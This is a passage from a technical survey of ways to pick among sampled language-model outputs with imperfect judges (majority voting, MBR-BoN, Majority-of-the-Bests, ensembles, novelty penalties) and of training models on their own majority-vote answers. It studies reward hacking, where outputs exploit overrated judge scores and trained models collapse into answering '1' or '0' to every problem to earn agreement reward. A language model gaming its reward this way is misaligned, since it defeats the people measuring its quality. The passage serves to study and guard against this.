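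The length rule in the last column subtracts a penalty from the judge's score, with smaller penalties for longer responses, and doesn't use agreement. On the general instructions and the helpfulness prompts, its win rates were between 49.9 and 52.7, compared with 49.0 to 52.5 for MBR-BoN. The small gains there could occur because Eurus's scores favor length more than the judges' scores do. Length doesn't explain the results with the two weakest judges on the harmlessness prompts, where MBR-BoN did clearly better than the length rule.

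How much computation MBR-BoN needs depends on how it compares responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the method impractical even for moderate N because the number of comparisons grows with the square of N, which is a serious problem if each comparison requires running a neural network. Jinnai and colleagues used the cosine similarity between embeddings, which can be averaged without comparing every pair. A candidate's average similarity to the pool equals the dot product of its unit-length vector and the mean of the pool's unit-length vectors, so computing time grows only in proportion to N. Even without this shortcut, computing the utilities took 2 seconds, compared with 134 seconds for generating the 128 responses.

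### Weighting votes by the judge's score

For questions with short answers, the judge can set how much each vote counts. Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores of the candidates that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ r(x, yᵢ) · 1[aᵢ = a]

If five samples answer 18 with scores of 0.4 each and three answer 20 with scores of 0.8 each, the totals are 2.0 and 2.4, so the rule returns 20, whereas a plain vote would return 18.

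The rule needs positive scores. Suppose five samples give one answer, each scoring −1, and a single sample gives another, scoring −2. The totals are −5 and −2, so the less common answer wins even though its score is worse. Many reward models produce negative scores, so developers should first convert them to positive numbers, for example with a logistic function.

In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) tested reward-weighted voting with two reward models, three language models and five sets of questions. With the reward model ArmoRM, reward-weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 cases, by 0.2 to 7.4 points, in line with Kuang and colleagues' results. But with the reward model GRM, it was 21 to 39 points less accurate than plain voting on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Rakhsha and colleagues don't explain the failure, but negative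 scores are a likely cause.

### Voting among the winners of best-of-N

Rakhsha and colleagues propose a different combination, Majority-of-the-Bests. It is based on the observation that best-of-N's answer depends heavily on which samples are in the pool. They estimated how often best-of-64 would return the right answer to each of 500 mathematics questions, and for about 175 of them the chance was between 10% and 90%. On such questions, the right answer is often the one best-of-N returns most frequently, even though any single run may miss it.

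Running best-of-N many times on fresh samples would reveal the most frequent winner, but at great expense. The method reuses one pool instead:

1. Draw N candidates and score each one once.
2. Pick m candidates at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and note the answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Return the answer that won most often.

The repetition isn't necessary, because the chance that each candidate wins has an exact formula. Rank the candidates from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). Candidate k wins if all m picks fall among the lowest k but not all among the lowest k − 1, which happens with probability

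(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

The method is therefore a vote in which each candidate's weight depends on its rank. If m is 1, every candidate has a weight of 1/N and the result is a plain majority vote. As m grows, the weight moves toward the top of the ranking. If m equals N, the top candidate has at least 63% of the weight, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend either setting m to √N or automatically choosing the value at which the distribution of winners changes least from one m to the next. The two approaches gave similar accuracy.

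The weights show how much each rule protects against an exploit. Suppose that in a pool of 128 candidates, the exploits all give the same wrong answer and score 1, and every other candidate gives the right answer and scores 0.5.

| Rule | Weight of a single exploit | Number of exploits needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.8% | 65 |
| Reward-weighted vote | 1.6% | 43 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests, m = 11 | 8.3% | 8 |
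| Best-of-N | 100% | 1 |

Majority-of-the-Bests stops a rare exploit, but it tolerates far fewer exploits than a plain vote does because a few top-ranked outputs can decide the result. This helps when the judge ranks outputs correctly. Eight correct answers out of 128 are enough to win if the judge ranks them at the top, while a plain vote would discard them.

Rakhsha and colleagues also give an example in which Majority-of-the-Bests beats both majority voting and best-of-N. A model answers a true-or-false question correctly 30% of the time. The judge gives correct answers one extra point, then adds exponentially distributed noise with a mean of one point. With unlimited samples, majority voting is always wrong and best-of-N is right 54% of the time. Majority-of-the-Bests is always right, because the correct answer wins best-of-N more often than the incorrect one. But if the model were correct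 only 25% of the time, best-of-N would be right 48% of the time and Majority-of-the-Bests would always be wrong.

The experiments used 128 samples for each of 500 questions per test. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with GRM as the judge. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Test | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Reward-weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
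|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.1 | 69.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 50.3 | 53.1 | 49.8 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 87.2 | 77.8 | 90.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 78.1 | 36.4 | 78.5 |

Rakhsha and colleagues report that Majority-of-the-Bests improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of test, language model and judge, but their detailed results show 23 gains, two exact ties and five losses of less than one point each. The largest gains, up to 11.4 points, were on MATH-500. Majority-of-the-Bests beat plain voting in all 30 combinations.

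Majority-of-the-Bests' lead over reward-weighted voting is less secure. With a newer judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, reward-weighted voting was more accurate in 5 of 15 cases, by up to 3.5 points. Reward-weighted voting uses the size of each score, which Majority-of-the-Bests discards, and this may help when the scores are well calibrated.

### Training several judges

Researchers have also tried to identify unreliable scores without comparing the candidates with one another. An early approach was to train several reward models and combine their scores, as Coste and colleagues did in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One cautious way to combine them is to give each output the lowest score that any of the models assigns.

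Suppose an answer deserves a score of 0.4. If one of three reward models overrates it by 0.6 and the other two score it correctly, the scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, and the lowest is accurate. If all three overrate it by 0.6 because they have learned to favor the same feature, such as length, the scores are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The lowest score is then as wrong as the average, and the models' agreement makes the wrong score look certain. An ensemble of translation metrics that share a bias has the same limit.

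Reward models are especially likely to share errors if they start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Each ensemble member is also another large model to train and run.

### Limiting how far selection can move from the model

Huang and colleagues take another route, which they call inference-time pessimism. It limits how much more often the system can return an output than the model would write it. For each output y, let w(y) be the probability that the system returns it, divided by the probability that the model writes it in a single draw. The amount by which the judge overrates the returned outputs, on average, is then at most

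√(E[w²] · ε²)

where the expectation is over the model's outputs and ε² is the judge's average squared error on them. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Keeping E[w²] small therefore limits the harm from the judge's errors, wherever they occur.

The method trades the expected score against this quantity. Maximizing the expected score minus (γ/2) · E[w²], where γ sets the strength of the penalty, gives

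w(y) = max(0, (r(x, y) − t) / γ)

The constant t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight increases linearly with the score, whereas under best-of-N it can reach N. The method samples approximately from this distribution by drawing candidates from the model and accepting each with a probability that depends on w.

Suppose 1% of outputs contain an exploit with a score of 1 and all others score 0.5. If γ is 0.1, then t is 0.405 and each exploit gets a weight of about 6. The system returns an exploit about 6% of the time, however many samples it draws, compared with 72% for best-of-128. If 60% of outputs contain the exploit, all other outputs get a weight of zero and the system always returns an exploit. Like consensus, the method depends on exploits being rare.

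As Huang and colleagues drew more samples on GSM8K with OASST as the judge, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy leveled off. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with their paper, describes the method as too cautious because it treats all departures from the model's usual outputs alike, including the good ones. The method also usually struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

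### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes penalizing individual responses that the judge may be unable to score reliably. The researchers ran typical responses through the reward model, recorded the activations of its tenth layer, and trained a second network to predict them. The prediction error should be larger for unusual responses than for familiar kinds, so the method lowers each response's score according to its error.

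Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses, but no human labels. The researchers used up to 5,000 responses to GSM8K training questions. A predictor that fit the activations more closely was no better at selecting responses, probably because it could also predict the activations of unusual ones. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network lowered accuracy considerably.

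Llama-3.2-3B generated up to 512 answers per question, and OASST was the judge. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

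On GSM8K, the combination ended 9.6 points above best-of-N and only 1.5 points below its own peak. On the other two tests, where the predictor had seen no responses to similar questions, the penalty did better without the judge. One of these tests, BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

The researchers attribute this result to the questions being too hard for the judge, which rewarded responses that only looked like good reasoning. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard support this explanation. Choosing from 512 answers by score gave 1.7% accuracy, down from 17.3% at a smaller N. A judge that only added noise would have done about as well as a random pick, but this one favored wrong answers, so including its score lowered the combination's accuracy.

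The penalty may also have worked partly by lowering the rank of badly formatted responses. The GSM8K prompt told the model to put its final answer after a row of number signs, and many otherwise good responses didn't. For one question, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The researchers acknowledge that on easy problems the penalty filters out badly formatted responses. Formatting could also explain their very low scores on MATH-500. In Rakhsha and colleagues' tests, best-of-N scored 52% to 57% on that benchmark, though with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. A simple program that rejects badly formatted answers might have produced some of the same gain. The researchers compared their method with three other modified forms of best-of-N, but not with majority voting, which needs no predictor.

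They also prove that the penalty can beat best-of-N in a simplified model, where responses follow a normal distribution and the judge's score equals true quality plus an error that depends only on irrelevant features. If that error varies as much as true quality does, best-of-N achieves about 71% of the quality that perfect selection would, whereas the penalized rule approaches 100% as N grows. The proof assumes the penalty detects exactly those irrelevant features. In this model best-of-N keeps improving with N, so the theory doesn't explain the decline in the experiments.

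A penalty on unfamiliar responses can lower the scores of good ones and miss familiar ones that are wrong. If developers train the predictor on responses from a model that already uses an exploit often, the exploit will look familiar and escape the penalty.

### Choosing a method for the judge at hand

The right combination depends on how well the judge performs on the intended task with the intended number of candidates. A developer can measure this by comparing best-of-N with a random sample and with plain consensus, using prompts for which the true quality of the outputs is known.

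| Judge | Result of the comparison | Short answers | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Best-of-N is no better than a random sample | Majority vote | MBR decoding, or MBR-BoN with a large β |
| Middling | Best-of-N beats a random sample but not consensus | Majority-of-the-Bests, or a reward-weighted vote | MBR-BoN with a tuned β |
| Strong | Best-of-N clearly beats consensus | Majority-of-the-Bests | Best-of-N with a tested N |

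The evidence conflicts on whether to use a weak judge's score at all. MBR-BoN did better than MBR decoding even with SHP-Large as the judge, but on BIG-Bench Hard, combining the judge's score with consensus in any way made results worse. The developer should therefore test consensus both with and without the score.

When the judge is middling and the outputs are free text, the developer has to choose β. Jinnai and colleagues found in a later analysis of their data that 10 prompts were enough to find a value that beat best-of-N. If this holds elsewhere, people could provide the ratings, since only the few outputs that win at some value of β would need them. The prompts used to choose β should be separate from those in the final test.

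Agreement adds less when the judge is strong. In free text, MBR-BoN with RM-Mistral-7B was no better than best-of-N. For short answers, Majority-of-the-Bests is still a reasonable choice, because it often gained several points and lost at most 1.9 points with any of the three judges.

A judge can be strong for one task and weak for another. SHP-XL had a correlation of 0.50 with Eurus on the helpfulness prompts and 0.14 on the harmlessness prompts. A judge's usefulness can also change after developers train the model against it, so they should repeat the comparison with samples from the newly trained model.

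## Using agreement as a training reward

Taking a majority vote over a model's outputs doesn't change the model, so a wrong answer that wins the vote doesn't become more common in later outputs. Some developers also train the model on the vote, rewarding each output whose answer matches the majority. The model can then earn more reward by giving the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is right.

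Training on agreement is appealing because it needs neither an answer key nor a learned judge. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards outputs that match a known answer, and such answers are expensive to collect for new or specialized subjects.

### The algorithm

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, and Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed nearly the same method at about the same time. Each training step has four parts:

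1. Sample several outputs for each prompt from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 outputs for each of 16 prompts.
2. Extract the final answers and take the most common one as the pseudo-label, which the training treats as the correct answer.
3. Give each output a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.

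The next step samples from the updated model, so the pseudo-labels can change as the model does.

Suppose 20 of 32 outputs answer 18, eight answer 20, and four give other answers. The average reward is 0.625. Outputs ending in 18 are 0.375 above the average, so they become more likely, while the others are 0.625 below it and become less likely. If the right answer is 20, the update makes the eight correct outputs less likely. If all 32 outputs agree, every reward equals the average, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

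### Why one fixed answer earns full reward

The average reward for a prompt is the winning answer's share of the vote. The table compares three hypothetical models on a large set of problems with many different answers.

| Model | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right in 70% of samples on every problem | 0.70 | 70% |
| Always right | 1.00 | 100% |
| Answers 1 to every problem | 1.00 | Near zero |

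The last two models earn the same reward, and learning to answer 1 to every problem is far easier than learning mathematics. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave the same warning in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* about a model that answers 0 to every problem.

Even without a single answer for all prompts, training can strengthen a mistake on one prompt. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how fast this happens. Let p be the share of outputs with the winning answer, and let β set the strength of a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized the reward minus this penalty, the new share would be

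p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts slightly ahead comes to dominate the outputs within a few rounds.

| Round | Winning wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

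Agreement rises from 40% to 97% while accuracy falls from 35% to 2%. If the right answer had started at 40%, training would have strengthened it just as quickly. In practice, each update produces only part of this change, and the proof assumes that the same answer remains the most common.

The answer that wins the initial vote may win by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates pseudo-labels that are wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong from those that are wrong because a small sample happened to favor another answer. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces only the second kind of error.

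### Early gains

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems and tested it on other contests. On two of the sets, training on the vote did about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, training on the vote reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually reached. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever set it was trained on.

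Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions without the answers. They used 64 samples per question for the vote and 32 of those for the update. The table shows the percentage of single samples that were correct before and after training. AMC is a high-school contest that is easier than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
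| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA's science questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. They also depended on the model already having some ability. Mistral-Nemo, which initially got only 0.8% of its AIME samples right, fell to zero after training.

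These figures probably overstate how much mathematics the models learned. Voting would have raised accuracy without any training, and part of the gain is single samples becoming as accurate as the vote. Some untrained models also often fail to give an answer in the required form, and almost any reward that requires an extractable answer would teach them to give one. In one later experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of outputs from which a program could extract an answer rose from 67% at the first step of training to 84% by the eighth.

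### Collapse into a single answer

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on the true answers kept improving the model. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent words followed by the answer 1. The average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same collapse on DAPO with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base.

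The answer that models converge on varies. In *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote new mathematics problems at every step and trained on its majority answers. One version did not filter out problems on which the samples disagreed too much. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on MATH-500 began to drop steeply after about 100 steps and ended at 11.6%, compared with 47.6% before training. The reasoning was often correct, but every response gave 0 as its final answer.

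He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Nearly all settings eventually failed in their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Voting was still more stable than most rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, and rewarding certainty about each token led to repetition.

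In a milder failure, the model doesn't collapse, but agreement can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 questions, once with majority answers and once with true ones. The most common answer's share of the vote rose much faster with majority answers. When that share neared its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy leveled off too.

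| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 33.1 | 59.1 |
| Majority answers | 22.1 | 52.3 | 80.4 |
| True answers | 62.7 | 82.6 | 90.8 |

Zuo and colleagues report that their method can approach the results of training on the test questions with true answers, but here the gap on AIME was 40 points. Some of that gap may come from the model trained on true answers memorizing them, since it saw the same 30 questions repeatedly. The early plateau is better evidence of the problem. When all samples for a question agree on a wrong answer, they all get the same reward, so the model can no longer learn from that question.

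### When wrong labels cancel out

Training that rewards the most common answer can help even on problems where that answer is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each update adds up the changes from many prompts and applies the total to parameters that all prompts share. In their measurements on two Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 prompts per update, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong labels can do harm if they push the parameters in the same direction.

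This can be put in numbers. For each prompt, the error is the difference between the update the vote suggests and the update the true answer suggests. Suppose a fraction ε of the B prompts in a batch have wrong labels, and errors and true-label updates have the same typical size. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between errors on different prompts (zero if their directions are unrelated), and ρ the average alignment between true-label updates. The part of the total error that points away from the true-label update, relative to the size of that update, is then

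√[ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)]

The table uses ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.02, which is close to the alignment Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Prompts per update | Unrelated errors, ρₑ = 0 | Errors with a shared direction, ρₑ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

In a large batch, independent errors largely cancel, while the useful part of the update adds up. Errors that share a direction also add up, so beyond a certain point larger batches barely help. Independent and shared errors affect a panel of voting models in the same way.

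To compare the vote with true answers in real models, Wilson and colleagues needed to correct for the choice of prompts, since even two true-label updates from different prompts point in somewhat different directions. They split the prompts into two halves and calculated

alignment = X / √(Y · Z)

where X is the cosine between the vote's update on one half and the true-label update on the other, Y is the cosine between the two true-label updates, and Z is the cosine between the two vote updates. A cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y 0.842 and Z 0.831, which gives an alignment of 0.997. On average, then, the vote and the true answers pushed the model in almost exactly the same direction. The estimates for four other Qwen and Llama models were also within error of 1.

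They then corrupted the true rewards for the same responses in two ways. One version flipped rewards at random, and the other withheld the reward from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Alignment, random flips | Alignment, length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With 20% of rewards wrong, random errors left the direction intact, while errors that followed the length rule removed most of the alignment. At 30%, the length-rule errors pushed the model slightly away from the right direction. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

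An ordinary reward model scored 0.982, a small but measurable shortfall. Its errors shared a direction because it favored the same kinds of response on every prompt. The majority vote has no such general preference at the start of training, which gives it an advantage over a learned judge. This advantage lasts only while the mistakes of the model being trained remain unrelated from prompt to prompt.

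These comparisons favored the vote by including only prompts with both right and wrong samples. The other prompts were left out because a true-label reward produces no update when all samples are right or all are wrong. But they include prompts the model never solves, where the vote can only reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues put the unsolved prompts back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment hardly changed, at 0.985, but the part of the update pointing away from the true-label direction grew from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true-label update's size. The errors from unsolved prompts still looked unrelated within one batch, but there was much more error to cancel.

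### Why short runs can look safe

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same prompts, once with majority answers and once with true answers. After 20 steps, they tested both versions on MATH-500.

| Training | Gain in single-sample accuracy | Accuracy of a vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.747 |
| Majority answers | +0.237 | 0.772 |
| True answers | +0.262 | 0.845 |

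Training on the vote produced 90% of the gain in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in voting accuracy. It mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, but it also corrected some mistakes. Of 66 difficult test problems with a wrong majority answer before training, 13 had the right one afterwards, nearly three times the proportion that random variation between samples would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so it must have corrected them using what it learned on others. He et al. found something similar with a reward for confidence. Training on problems the model got wrong led it to the right answers on two unseen problems.

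These results don't contradict the collapses, because the run was short. Shafayat and colleagues' model had processed more prompts by the time its accuracy peaked and had received at least ten times as many parameter updates at the same learning rate.

| Run | Prompts per step | Steps | Prompts processed | State of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 256 | 20 | 5,120 | Better than before training |
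| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | 16 | 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 | At its peak |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | 16 | 1,200 | 19,200 | Collapsed |
| He and colleagues, DAPO | about 70 | about 1,000 | about 70,000 | Collapsed |

Batch size may also have mattered. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the true-label update starts to outweigh the part specific to each prompt in a batch of around 37 to 66 prompts, depending on the model. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16, so errors had less chance to cancel within each update. But He and colleagues used larger batches and their model still collapsed, so small batches can't be the whole explanation.

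Errors that are unrelated within a batch can also become related over time. Between steps 3 and 11 of Wilson and colleagues' run, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true-label updates. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated. A bias this small matters little over nine steps, but nobody has measured whether it stays small over a thousand.

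Errors most clearly share a direction when the model gives the same answer to every problem. Suppose the model can't solve a group of hard problems and its guesses are scattered, but it guesses 1 slightly more often than anything else. Then 1 wins the vote with only a few of the samples, and training on each problem pushes the model toward answering 1. That makes 1 more likely to win on other problems, so the errors grow more similar as training continues. This would explain why harder data leads to earlier collapse, but confirming it would require tracking the alignment of errors throughout a run that collapses.

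### Training translation models on MBR-selected outputs

A developer can apply a version of the same method to free text by translating many sentences with MBR decoding, then training the model on the selected translations. The trained model can produce similar translations without drawing and comparing many samples each time. Finkelstein and Freitag (2023) found in *MBR and QE Finetuning* that translation models improved significantly after training on their own selected outputs. When a large language model supplied the candidates instead, the selected translations were better training data than human translations. In *Chasing COMET*, Guttmann and colleagues (2024) used COMET to select the outputs and reported improvements for every language pair they tested, including pairs with little training data.

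Training on a fixed set of selected translations is less likely to cause collapse than rewarding agreement, because the selection compares samples drawn from the model before the update. A model that began to write the same sentence for every source would no longer match the training data. Collapse becomes more likely if developers reward the current model for resembling its own samples, because identical outputs match perfectly.

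The model can still learn the utility function's biases. Suppose 1% of translations have a flaw that the utility overrates so much that a flawed candidate wins whenever one is present. With 100 candidates per sentence, a flawed translation wins for 63% of sentences. A model that imitated this data perfectly would produce the flaw in 63% of its translations, and a second round of selection would make it almost universal. If the utility doesn't overrate the flaw, MBR decoding rejects it as an outlier, and training makes it rarer. The same concern applies to preference data chosen with MBR-BoN.

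The data-filtering experiments of Pombal and colleagues and the inflated automatic scores of Shy-hunyuan-MT are indirect evidence that models absorb a metric's preferences. Neither case involved training on MBR outputs alone, so the size of the effect for this method is uncertain.

A developer could measure the effect of training by comparing the model's outputs before and after, using greedy decoding both times. Human raters should score both sets of outputs, and a program should count errors that the utility is known to miss, such as the wrong numbers that COMET missed.

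### Warning signs and safeguards

The most dependable safeguard is to decide when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, for this purpose. Accuracy on those problems peaked at about the same step as accuracy on all their other tests, so stopping at that peak gave nearly the best results on the other tests too. All those tests were in competition mathematics, so a model intended for several subjects needs labeled problems from each. With one answer per problem, the standard error on 170 problems is nearly 4 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. Sampling several answers per problem would give a steadier estimate.

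The labeled problems also let the developer compare agreement with accuracy. When Wilson and colleagues trained on the vote, the gap between the average reward and the model's accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 over the run, but it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when they trained on true answers. High agreement alone is not a warning sign, since the reward in one of Shafayat and colleagues' runs on easier prompts settled near 0.9 without any collapse.

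Some signs of collapse can be detected without known answers. The reward and the KL divergence both jumped suddenly during the collapse on DAPO, though this gave little advance notice. The randomness of the model's text is a less reliable sign, because it dropped in He and colleagues' experiments, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random words before its answer. A more direct check would be to count how often each pseudo-label appears across different prompts. If 1 is the majority answer for 5% of problems at the start and 30% a few hundred steps later, the model is probably learning a default answer.

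Removing prompts with little agreement has some of the strongest experimental support. *SeRL* reached 52.6% on MATH-500 with its filter and 11.6% without it. The filter dropped problems on which the samples agreed too little, or so much that little remained to learn. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO problems with the highest agreement and saw no collapse in three passes. Accuracy came close to that of training on the full set with true answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong. These filters can't remove mistakes that the model makes consistently, and they exclude the hard problems from which it might have learned most.

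Using fresh prompts is a more doubtful safeguard. Wilson and colleagues recommend new and varied prompts to keep the same errors from accumulating, but they didn't test this. At 16 prompts per step, one pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so Shafayat and colleagues' model began to decline before it had seen two thirds of the problems once. *SeRL* generated new problems at every step and still collapsed without its filter. Training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, by contrast, remained stable. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model can settle on a separate answer for each of a few questions, after which the updates shrink to almost nothing, while a constant supply of new questions rewards a rule that works for all of them. Repeating a small set avoids collapse, but the model also keeps any wrong answers it has settled on. Fresh prompts are therefore worth using only with a filter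 and a labeled test set.

The pseudo-labels can also come from a frozen copy of the original model. Answering 1 to everything then earns a reward only where the original majority answer was 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, frozen labels delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model, even though they were nearly as accurate (33% right compared with 35%). Frozen labels probably make learning slower but safer, which would suit long runs better than short ones.

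Yang and colleagues reduced the influence of prompts whose samples gave very few different answers and changed how they weighted votes. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5%, far below the 62.7% with true answers. Checks from outside the model have more potential because they can overturn a popular mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using tools to check answers before rewarding them, so that a wrong answer doesn't gain votes in every round just because it was common at the start.
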